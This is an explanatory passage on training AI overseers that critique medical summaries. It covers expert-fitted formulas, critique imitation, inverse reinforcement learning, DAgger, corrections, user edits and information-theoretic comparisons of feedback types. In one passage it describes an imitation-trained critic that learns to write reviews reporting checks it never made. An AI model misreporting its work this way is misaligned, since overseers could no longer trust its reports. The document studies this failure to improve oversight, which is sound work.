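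Applying an expert's criterion consistently is harmful when the criterion is wrong. Armstrong describes a study of more than 26,000 Israeli conscripts in which interviewers predicted each man's success in the military, which the researchers measured by the absence of disciplinary offences such as desertion. Interviewers favoured independent men, although there was little reason to expect independence to prevent such offences. The formulas applied this preference every time and did slightly worse than the interviewers, with a correlation of 0.216 against 0.230. Armstrong similarly argues that when academic reviewers are biased against surprising findings, an author with such a finding is better off if the reviewers are unreliable.

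A formula also can't take account of a decisive fact that is missing from its list of cues. The standard example is a racehorse with a broken leg. Anyone at the track would notice the injury, but a formula based on past races would not account for it. Armstrong says that no researchers had found this to be a serious problem in practice. But most of these studies gave people and formulas the same cues, so people rarely had the chance to notice a decisive fact that the formula lacked.

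All these comparisons need a measure of the truth other than the expert's opinion. If the hospital tests its formula only against the doctor's scores, every disagreement counts as the formula's error, so the hospital can never find that the formula is better than she is. The hospital would need something like a record of prescribing mistakes made by clinicians who relied on the summaries.

### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the expert's reasoning

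The psychologist Paul Hoffman called a formula fitted to an expert's judgements "paramorphic", meaning that it simulates her judgements by adding up weighted cues, although she may not reach them that way.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an experiment in which people learned, through repeated feedback, to estimate values that researchers had assigned to ellipses. The researchers calculated each value by multiplying the ellipse's size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the results, so the effect of each property depended on the others. People's estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values. Weighted sums of the three properties, with weights fitted to people's estimates, reached 0.89. Sums with equal weights reached 0.97, even though the true rule was not a weighted sum.

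Dawes also questioned whether the fitted formulas captured any special skill in how experts weigh cues. If they did, their weights should work better than random ones. He and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five tasks. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The figures below are correlations with the truth.

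| Task | People | Formula fitted to people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting grades (Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting grades (Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

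On average, random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, and equal weights did better on every task. This is possible because different weights can produce similar scores. If two cues are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, a formula that counts the first cue double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second cue double. An overseer that gives safety twice the weight of readability could therefore score most summaries much like an overseer that does the reverse.

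Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors recorded did predict survival.

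Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found a similar pattern in hiring. Psychologists with doctorates had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, before giving each an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights, keeping the weights the same for every candidate within a simulation. These combinations reliably predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists were no more accurate than would be expected from drawing new random weights for every candidate. The seven ratings also came from the psychologists, so the result is evidence only against the way they combined them.

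For an AI overseer, finding the cues is usually the hard part. Once someone has established that summary A contains an unsupported dose, almost any sensible formula will give it a lower score. The doctor's skill is in establishing that the dose appears nowhere in the record. In judgemental bootstrapping, a person does that work, so the method's success is weak evidence that an overseer can learn to do it.

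### Training a critic on expert critiques

A language model can learn from a whole written review. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a patient's record, a summary and the doctor's review, and trains it to predict the review one word (or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is again the cross-entropy, summed over every word the doctor wrote. After training on enough reviews, the model can write its own.

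Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of summaries that answered a question about a passage, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But tests that compared writing critiques with telling good answers from bad ones suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they did not express in their critiques, so a critic trained this way may detect a flaw and still fail to explain it.

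In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They also compared different critiques of the same code. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. The critic also reported problems that did not exist, but contractors working with it did so less often than the critic alone. Because the training relied heavily on comparisons, imitation alone can't explain the critic's success.

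Imitation training can lower a model's loss while making its verdicts worse, because the loss counts every word equally. Suppose a review has 40 words, one of which is the verdict. If training raises the probability of each of the other 39 words from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls by 7.1. If the probability of the correct verdict drops from 0.9 to 0.1 at the same time, the loss rises by only 2.2. The loss falls overall, even though the model now writes in the doctor's style and usually reaches the wrong verdict. Developers can give the verdict more weight, but that doesn't ensure that the explanation before it is sound.

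A demonstration may describe work that the learner cannot do. Suppose a doctor writes in her review that she checked the nursing notes. If the developer leaves those notes out of the training data, the model cannot check them, but it can still lower its loss by learning to write "checked the nursing notes". Its reviews will then report checks it never made. To teach the checking itself, the developer has to give the model access to the documents and record which ones the doctor opened and what she looked for in each.

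### Inferring what the expert is aiming for

If the overseer can open and search documents, the developer could train it to copy the doctor's actions. That would work until the hospital moved the nursing notes to a different system. An overseer that had learned the purpose of those actions might find another way to check the dose.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it a good choice. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an influential version that works by matching features:

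1. The developer lists features of each situation that might matter, such as whether the reviewer has just checked a dose or opened a document. The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights *w*.
2. The developer adds up each feature over a demonstration, usually counting later steps slightly less, and averages the totals over all the demonstrations. This gives a list of numbers, *μ*ᴱ, for the expert.
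3. The learner starts with an arbitrary policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and the developer calculates the same averages, *μ*, for that policy.
4. The algorithm finds the weights, within a fixed limit on their overall size, that give the expert the largest possible lead over every policy tried so far.
5. If that lead is very small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to the list and returns to step 4.

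The method works because a policy's total expected reward is *w* · *μ*, the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching average. Suppose, ignoring the discount for later steps, that the doctor checks six doses and opens three documents per record on average. A learner with the same averages earns the same reward as she does, whatever the weights are. Both earn 9 if the weights are 2 for each dose checked and −1 for each document opened, and both earn 6 if the weights are 1 and 0. The learner may have to alternate between several policies to match her averages.

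The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without discovering her actual weights. This is useful if the goal is good behaviour, but a drawback if we want to know her reasons. Demonstrations alone often can't identify her weights, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every weight is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so any demonstration is optimal.

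The guarantee also covers only the features on the list. If the developer records how many doses were checked but not which ones, the learner can match the doctor by checking six easy doses. And the method takes the expert's aims as given. When Abbeel and Ng tested it in a driving simulator, the learner reproduced several styles of driving, including one in which the demonstrator tried to hit other cars.

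### Situations the demonstrations never covered

Demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent expert gets into. A learner makes mistakes the expert wouldn't, and these can lead to situations for which it has no example to follow. It is then more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose an overseer takes 20 steps to review a record and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would make an average of 0.2 mistakes per record. In the worst case, the first mistake, perhaps opening the medication list from an earlier admission, puts it in a situation the doctor never demonstrated, and every later step is wrong too. The average is then about 2 mistakes. For a 40-step review, the averages are 0.4 and about 7. While the chance of a first mistake remains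 small, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of mistakes in this worst case.

A critic that writes a long review has this problem because each sentence becomes part of the context for the next, while a formula that scores each summary separately avoids it. If the critic begins by wrongly stating that the record has no discharge letter, it may then reject details that the letter supports. More demonstrations of the same kind may reduce the chance of a first mistake, but they do little to show the overseer how to recover from one. The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations that the overseer itself reaches.

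Demonstrations, unlike preference labels, also require an expert who can do the task. A doctor may have time to choose between two reviews of a very long record but not to write a good one. Planting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did, avoids part of this difficulty, because a doctor who has changed a dose herself can describe the error accurately without having to find it. The critic's results on naturally occurring bugs suggest that a model trained this way can also find errors nobody planted. But people can only plant errors they can think of, and a summariser may make others.

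## Learning from corrections

A correction always responds to something the learner did, so it covers situations the learner actually gets into. It is also usually small. If a doctor changes four words in the learner's one-page summary, those changes point to what she objected to. The best-known method, which comes from robotics, uses the fact that corrections cover the learner's own situations but doesn't use the fact that they are small.

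### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to limit compounding error. It works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task several times, and the developer records each situation and what the expert did in it.
2. The developer trains a learner to predict the expert's action from the situation.
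3. The learner does the task itself, and its own choices, including its mistakes, determine which situations come next.
4. The expert goes through those situations and gives the action she would have taken in each.
5. The developer adds her answers to all the earlier data, trains a new learner on the whole collection and returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the learner that does best in a separate test.

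Suppose the hospital's overseer again opens the medication list from an earlier admission. In step 4 the doctor answers that she would close it and open the current one. The next version of the overseer then has an example of how to recover from this mistake.

Ross and colleagues compare upper limits on how many more mistakes a learner can make than the expert. For a learner trained only on demonstrations, the limit is *T*²ε, where *T* is the number of steps and ε is the chance of a mistake in situations the expert gets into. If ε is 1%, the limit is 4 extra mistakes for a 20-step review and 16 for a 40-step review. After enough rounds of DAgger, the limit is roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learners reached, and *u* is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert handles everything afterwards. If *u* is 1 and ε is still 1%, the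 limits for the same two reviews are 0.2 and 0.4.

These figures may be optimistic. The learner encounters more varied situations than the expert does, so ε may well be higher. Also, *u* is small only if an expert could quickly repair the mistake. If an early error ruins the rest of the review no matter what anyone does next, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

DAgger worked well in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a learner trained on a person's driving kept falling off the track however many laps the person drove, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. A learner trained with DAgger also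 got stuck, but then received examples of how to get free.

The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program used its prediction of each letter to help predict the next. DAgger raised the share of letters identified correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. A critic that writes long reviews depends much more on its own earlier output, so it might gain more.

DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time because she has to give an answer for every situation, including those the learner handled well. A hundred reviews of 20 steps each would need 2,000 answers per round. Developers can instead let the expert step in only when something looks wrong. This saves her time, but makes it unclear what she means when she does nothing.

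### Turning a correction into a preference

DAgger treats the expert's answer as the right one. More cautiously, the developer can assume that the corrected version is better than the original, though perhaps not the best possible. The developer can then use the Bradley-Terry model as before, with the corrected version as the preferred one.

In the earlier example with support and length, overseers with weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fitted the doctor's labels equally well. Suppose the doctor then corrects a summary by removing an unsupported dose, leaving the length unchanged. The corrected version scores 1 higher on support and the same on length, a difference of (1, 0).

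Suppose the three sets of weights start out equally likely, with a probability of 0.33 each. The developer can update these probabilities by multiplying each one by the probability that its set of weights gave to the doctor's preference, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

| Weights (support, length) | Probability of the corrected version | Updated probability of these weights |
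|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.35 |

Another label on one of the original pairs would have left all three at 0.33. Ten corrections like this one would make (2, 0) about 290 times as likely as (0, 2), but only about six times as likely as (1, 1).

A preference label on the same two versions would give exactly the same update, so the benefit of a correction comes from which pair the doctor compares. But only someone who has already noticed that the dose is unsupported can produce the second version.

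The developer could learn even more from some pairs. If the doctor preferred a better-supported summary that was also shorter, the three probabilities would become 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33. But the developer has to suspect that length matters before looking for such a pair. The doctor's edit keeps length, tone, layout and everything else she doesn't change constant, without anyone having to think of them.

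As noted earlier, these pairs break the independence condition that usually justifies the Bradley-Terry model, because one output is made by editing the other. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) replaces that condition with an assumption about how people edit. If an ideal model would write text B three times as often as text A, the paper assumes that people turn A into B three times as often as they turn B into A. Edits then follow a Bradley-Terry model in which texts that need less editing score higher. Taken literally, the assumption means that a doctor who removes unsupported doses must occasionally put one back, so it is best understood as a convenient approximation for people who usually improve what they edit.

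### Early and late corrections to a robot

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tested the use of corrections as preferences on a robot arm. The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's planned movement before it happens, and takes control if the plan looks wrong. While the operator steers, the robot's controller keeps producing plans without carrying them out. The researchers pair each rejected plan with the movement the arm made from the same position, then train the controller to favour that movement.

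The new system succeeded more often on average than HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the operator takes over when something goes wrong and the robot learns to copy the corrective movements. Across tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, average success rose from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3% with the new system for one type of controller, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another.

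However, the new system differed from HG-DAgger in two ways. It used early corrections instead of late ones, and preference training instead of copying. Jiang and colleagues also tested each combination of timing and training method, with few initial demonstrations and five correction sessions each. The averages below cover four tasks, with 25 trials per task.

| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixture |
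|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the correction | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring it to the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Preference training beat copying only when all the corrections were early. It did slightly worse than copying when they were late, and far worse when they were a mixture of early and late. Copying from the mixture came within two percentage points of the best result, so the large headline gain is weak evidence that preference training is better in general.

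Timing had a clearer effect on what the robots learned to do. A late correction begins with the arm recovering from an error. Robots trained on late corrections made such recovery movements about ten times as often when nothing had gone wrong. Similarly, if the doctor waited until an overseer had written a false statement and then added a retraction, the overseer might learn to retract true statements.

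### What the timing of an intervention reveals

When a person lets a robot carry on for ten seconds before stopping it, the timing is evidence about when its behaviour became unacceptable. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into matching coloured holes. They could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, but its movements were fixed in advance.

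The researchers tried to infer which position the person was aiming for. At the start of a correction, the researchers knew where the person had grabbed the robot's arm and which way the person first pushed it. Adding when the person intervened improved the estimate, except when the data included corrections made in the last tenth of the movement. Once the researchers knew where the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people usually let go very close to the target. Many people also waited until the robot had almost finished, when little was left to infer.

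In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 of these corrections to train models that score the robot's behaviour. They trained one model on what people did after stepping in, treating each moment of the correction as better than the matching moment of the robot's plan. They trained another only on what happened beforehand, assuming that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person intervened.

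Both models could locate the target. The model trained on the corrections themselves estimated the target distribution more closely (KL divergence of 0.07) than the one trained on the lead-up (0.16). Combining the two sources did not significantly improve on either. The lead-up was more useful for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the corrections. Training used the known positions of the targets, so the results don't show that corrections alone would reveal them. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not test whether a robot guided by these scores would behave better.

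People's opinion of the robot also affects when they intervene. Wang and colleagues report from their earlier work that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. If doctors do the same, an early interruption might reflect how competent the overseer seems as well as its mistake.

When a doctor corrects a finished review, the location of her change gives the developer much of the information that its timing would. If she changes only the sentence "the medication list supports this dose", the developer knows which step went wrong without knowing when she noticed it.

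### Learning from edited text

People often edit AI-written drafts for their own purposes, which gives developers corrections they didn't have to request. The studies here used such edits to train models that write, but a developer could use the same kinds of edits to train an overseer.

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained a model on doctors' and scribes' edits to medical notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded consultations. One edit changed "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain", and another changed it to "Confirms chest pain". The researchers aligned each draft with its edited version word by word, then trained the model to make deleted words less likely and both added and unchanged words more likely. On these edits, the method did better than direct preference optimization, which compares whole versions.

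Misra and colleagues compared different ways to train a model on the same edits. One model learned to write the edited text, treating it as a demonstration. Another was trained with direct preference optimization to favor the edited text over the draft. A third combined both objectives. The "users" were language models with hidden style preferences. Thorough users fixed every departure from those preferences, while partial users fixed only some at a time. The table shows how much editing thorough users still had to do on new summaries, relative to the draft's length.

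| Training | Edits from thorough users | Edits from partial users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Edited text as a demonstration | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Edited text preferred to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Demonstration training barely helped when users only partly corrected the drafts, since a half-corrected draft is a poor example to copy. Preference training did better with these users because it only needs the edited draft to be an improvement. When users corrected drafts thoroughly, preference training was worse than no training, perhaps partly because the model tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, but not for emails when users made only partial corrections.

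Developers can also try to put the reason for an edit into words. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare each draft with its edited version and describe the preference behind the change, such as "bullet points". For a new document, the system retrieved the descriptions from the most similar past documents and added them to its instructions. In tests with a simulated user, this cut the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

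The researchers also checked whether each description was closer to the user's hidden preference for that kind of document than to the preferences for other kinds. Across the four versions of the system, 48% to 57% of descriptions for summaries and 36% to 49% for emails met this test, compared with 20% and 25% by chance. In both tasks, the version with the most accurate descriptions needed the most editing. The differences between versions were often small relative to the variation between runs, and the researchers assessed accuracy with an automatic measure of text similarity. Still, a system can clearly save a user a lot of editing while being wrong about why the user edits.

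### Correcting the overseer's verdicts

If the doctor only flips an overseer's verdict, the developer gets a label on a case the overseer got wrong. This label is useful for the same reason DAgger is, but it doesn't identify which part of the summary the overseer misjudged. If she also corrects the overseer's comment, she supplies a rationale. A developer might also use her correction to refine an explicit rule or revise a rubric.

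The developer could instead ask her to make the smallest change to the summary that would reverse her verdict. This would produce a pair of summaries like the one in the support-and-length example, with a different verdict on each.

The developer shouldn't train the overseer on the corrected cases alone. If the new examples are all summaries that the overseer wrongly accepted, they will all be labeled "reject", and the overseer may simply become stricter. DAgger avoids this by keeping the earlier data and asking the expert to label the cases the learner got right as well as those it got wrong.

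### When the expert changes nothing

A doctor may leave a sentence unedited because she checked it, because she didn't notice it or because she had another patient waiting. Most of these methods treat all three as approval. Yao and colleagues reinforce every word left unedited, although the doctors and scribes were doing their ordinary work and weren't told to produce good training data. Gao and colleagues' system keeps its current description of the user's preference whenever the user makes few or no edits. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, letting go of the controls counts as accepting the robot's latest plan.

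Suppose 100 summaries contain an unsupported dose and the doctor catches 70 of them. Her records then contain 70 rejections and 30 acceptances, and an overseer trained on them would probably still learn to reject such summaries. But her misses are unlikely to be random. If she rarely opens scanned letters, she may miss nearly all the errors whose evidence is in them, and the overseer will learn to accept those errors. The hospital could reduce the problem by recording which documents she opened and counting an unchanged sentence as approved only if she marked it as checked.

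### Edits with more than one cause

The doctor's correction removed an unsupported dose, but if she replaced "50 mg twice daily" with "dose not recorded", she also removed a number and added a stock phrase. The correction is therefore evidence against an overseer that relies on length, but not against one that penalises numbers or rewards "not recorded". A correction from a wrong dose to the right one would help, because both versions would contain a number and neither would contain the phrase.

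Gao and colleagues' system made mistakes of this kind. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted a tweet-like style with simple English and emojis. After more than 190 rounds, the system's description of this preference correctly included emojis but also included "whimsical bullet-point summaries". The user wanted bullet points for a different kind of document.

### Anchoring on the draft

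People who start from a given number or text tend to end up close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads the overseer's review before the record may check the review's claims but never look for what it omits. Her corrected version then has the same omission as the original, so training the overseer to prefer her version can't teach it to include what was missing.

An edited draft may stay close to the original because the original was good, so closeness alone isn't evidence of anchoring. To measure anchoring, the hospital could give different doctors different drafts for the same record. If their final versions differ in the direction of the drafts they received, the drafts are influencing their judgement. A doctor could also avoid anchoring by recording her own verdict before seeing the overseer's, but she would then have to review the whole case herself and would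 lose much of the time that corrections save.

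## How much each kind of feedback reveals

A preference label is a click, a demonstration may be a page of writing, and a correction may be four changed words. Researchers can compare them by treating each as a choice the doctor makes. How much a choice reveals about her standard depends on what else she could have chosen and how reliably she picks what she thinks is best.

### Feedback as a choice

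Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for many kinds of feedback. The developer specifies a choice set, meaning the options the doctor is assumed to have had. If *r*(*c*) is the value of option *c* by her standard, the probability that she picks *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β *r*(*c*)) / the sum of exp(β *r*(*c*′)) over every option *c*′ in the choice set

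The number β measures how reliable she is. When β is 0, she picks at random, and when it is large, she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Feedback | Choice set |
|---|---|
| Preference label | The two summaries she saw |
| Demonstration | Every review she could have written |
| Correction | Every change she could have made to the draft |

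Developers can observe the choice set only for preference labels. For demonstrations and corrections they have to guess it, and the guess affects the conclusion. In the earlier example, the doctor removed an unsupported dose from a summary. When the developer treated this as a choice between the draft and the corrected version, the probabilities of the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on support and length changed from 0.33 each to 0.42, 0.24 and 0.35. If the developer instead assumes that the doctor could also have added a paragraph that only makes the summary longer, with or without removing the dose, the same correction gives 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28, because a doctor who valued length would probably have added the paragraph.

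If she never considered adding a paragraph, the extra confidence is unjustified. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk with choice sets that nobody observes.

Some feedback also has to be translated into a comparison before the formula can apply. For a person switching off a robot, Jeon and colleagues compare the robot staying where it is with the robot carrying on as planned. For a person punishing a robot, they compare what the robot did with what the person expected, since studies have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A doctor's "reject" might similarly mean that a summary was worse than she had come to expect from this summariser, so she could judge the same summary differently next year if her expectations had changed.

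The expert also chooses which kind of feedback to give. If she usually edits bad summaries but rejects one outright, she may have thought it was beyond repair. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating this decision as another choice, with its own choice set.

### Measuring information in bits

Suppose the doctor cares most about one of eight flaws. The developer knows this, but considers all eight equally likely to be the one. By the doctor's standard, a critique of the flaw she cares most about is worth 1 point more than a critique of any other.

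If the expert chooses among eight critiques, one for each possible flaw, and never makes a mistake, her choice identifies the flaw. This provides 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can narrow eight possibilities to one. A choice between two critiques provides at most 1 bit. The developer can get the full bit by offering two longer critiques that each cover a different half of the flaws, so that her choice rules out four of them.

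When she makes mistakes, the developer learns less. The information gain is

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given her standard)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the developer is about her answer. The second is how uncertain her answer would be even to someone who knew her standard.

| β | Two-way choice: picks the better critique | Information gain | Eight-way choice: picks the best critique | Information gain |
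|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | 28% | 0.12 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits | 51% | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 bits | 89% | 2.17 bits |
| No mistakes | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 3 bits |

When the doctor is reliable, an eight-way choice is much more informative than a two-way choice. When she is less reliable (β = 1), the two-way choice is slightly more informative, because the eight-way choice gives her seven wrong options.

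In a real demonstration, a doctor chooses from far more than eight possible critiques, so her choice could in principle reveal far more than 3 bits. But much of what she writes in a review, such as whether she puts "reject" or "not acceptable", has little to do with her standard.

The formula also helps a developer decide which pairs to show her. An older method looks for pairs where the developer can't predict the answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that two identical options are among the best possible questions by that measure, even though the answer is worthless. Information gain gives this question a value of zero, because the person is as uncertain as the developer. It favours pairs where the developer can't predict the answer but the person would find it easy. In their tests, human participants rated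 questions chosen this way as easier to answer.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations against comparisons in gridworlds, which are maps of coloured squares that a program has to cross. The reward for a route was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of its squares, and the program had to infer the three weights. It could ask for ten demonstrations, ten comparisons, or whichever looked more informative at each step. The researchers used four maps for teaching and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 sets of true weights.

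The program learned a lot from demonstrations at first, but their benefit soon levelled off. It learned more slowly from comparisons, but they eventually identified the weights more precisely. The program that could ask for either did better than one with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than one with comparisons alone. A likely reason is that a demonstration shows only the best route. Once all the remaining possible weights give the same best routes, further demonstrations add nothing, but a comparison between two worse routes can still distinguish between those weights.

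These results probably overstate the value of demonstrations. The simulated people never made mistakes, and the experiment counted a demonstration and a comparison as one question each, regardless of how long each would take a real person.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that, if people follow the reward-rational formula, collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives the developer at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration reveals the same amount whenever the person gives it, but comparisons are more useful afterwards because the developer can choose pairs that address whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The proof assumes that the developer receives demonstrations without choosing what they cover. If the hospital picks which records the doctor reviews, that assumption fails, and the proof no longer shows that starting with demonstrations is at least as informative.

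In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than the order. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, a program learned a driving task as well as it did with 30 comparisons alone. Matching that combination with comparisons alone took 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the robot arm, which the researchers attribute to that task being hard to demonstrate well.

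In another experiment, 15 people trained a real robot arm in two ways, with either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. But the participants rated the robot as clearly better at the task when they had trained it with the mixture. Many struggled to steer the arm, and some robots trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the target. This suggests that the simulations overestimated how well people demonstrate.

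If doctors find writing a good review much harder than recognising one, the hospital might start training the overseer with a few careful reviews and spend the rest of the doctors' time on comparisons.

### When the expert makes mistakes

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that starting with demonstrations is not always best. In a gridworld, they calculated the information gain from the most informative demonstration and the most informative comparison at different levels of human reliability (β), using the same β for both. Demonstrations revealed more when the person was reliable, and comparisons revealed more when the person was unreliable.

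They constructed a simpler example to explain why. The person cares about one of several issues and takes one of two opposite positions on it. Each issue has two extreme options and many moderate ones, which reveal less about the person's position. In a demonstration, the person can choose any option. A reliable person usually picks the extreme option that matches their position, but an unreliable person often picks a moderate one simply because there are so many. A comparison can offer only the two extremes, but it may ask about an issue the person doesn't care about. For the settings they plotted, comparisons were better below a β of about 1 and demonstrations were better above it. With only one issue, comparisons were better at every β.

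A doctor reviewing a summary in a hurry might write several mild remarks about style. Asking her to choose between a summary with an invented dose and one with a missing medicine would show which flaw she considers worse, but to offer that choice, the developer must already suspect that these are the flaws that matter to her.

Developers rarely know β and often set it to 1. Setting it too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose the doctor's true weights are (2, 0) and she slips once, choosing a longer summary over a better-supported one. That one mistake multiplies the odds of the weights (0, 2) over the true ones by about seven if the developer assumes that β is 1, and by about 400 if the developer assumes that β is 3. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true standard falls exponentially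 as the assumed β rises.

They recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, by asking people to apply a standard that the developer already knows. In a study with seven people, they made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. A hospital could estimate β in a similar way by giving doctors a written rule and some summaries with planted errors, then counting how often their labels and their reviews follow the rule.

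Estimating β worked surprisingly well for some systematic biases. One set of simulated people was both short-sighted and too focused on extreme moments. For them, the program lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour with β set to 1, 11% with an estimated β, and 5% with an exact model of their biases. But estimating β didn't help when simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next.

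### What an hour of the expert's time buys

The doctor has to read the record whether she chooses a critique or writes one. Suppose reading takes ten minutes, recording a two-way choice is then instant, and writing her own critique reveals as much as the eight-way choice in the table. At β = 1, writing is never worth the extra time. At β = 2, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about three and a half minutes, while at β = 4 it can add almost 15 minutes. The doctor's reliability can therefore matter more than how quickly she writes.

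Bıyık and colleagues score each possible question by its information gain minus the burden it places on the person answering. They prove that the program should stop asking once every question's burden exceeds its information gain. The developer has to decide how many minutes of a person's time one bit of information is worth, and the burden can include more than the time spent answering. In their robot study, the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, or roughly 11 minutes for all 15, and several participants complained about the wait.

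Misra and colleagues' experiment with edited summaries is a fairer comparison on language models, because each pair of methods used exactly the same edits. Treating the edited text as a demonstration worked better when users edited thoroughly, while treating it as preferable to the draft worked better when they edited only partially. However, the experiment used no real expert's time, and the researchers were training models to write rather than to judge.

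None of these experiments compared overseers trained on different kinds of feedback that took experts the same amount of time to produce. Ghosal and colleagues left time and mental effort out of their calculations. A hospital could make this comparison by giving two similar groups of doctors the same records and the same number of hours. One group would label pairs and the other would write reviews. The hospital would then train a copy of the same model on each group's feedback and compare the two overseers on new summaries.

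### What unlimited data leave open

More feedback can't distinguish two standards that would produce exactly the same feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds, assuming people behave as the learning method expects.

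Flawless demonstrations reveal which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. They also reveal almost nothing about situations the expert never enters. Less reliable demonstrations reveal more, provided mistakes follow the formula exactly and the developer knows β, because worse mistakes are then rarer.

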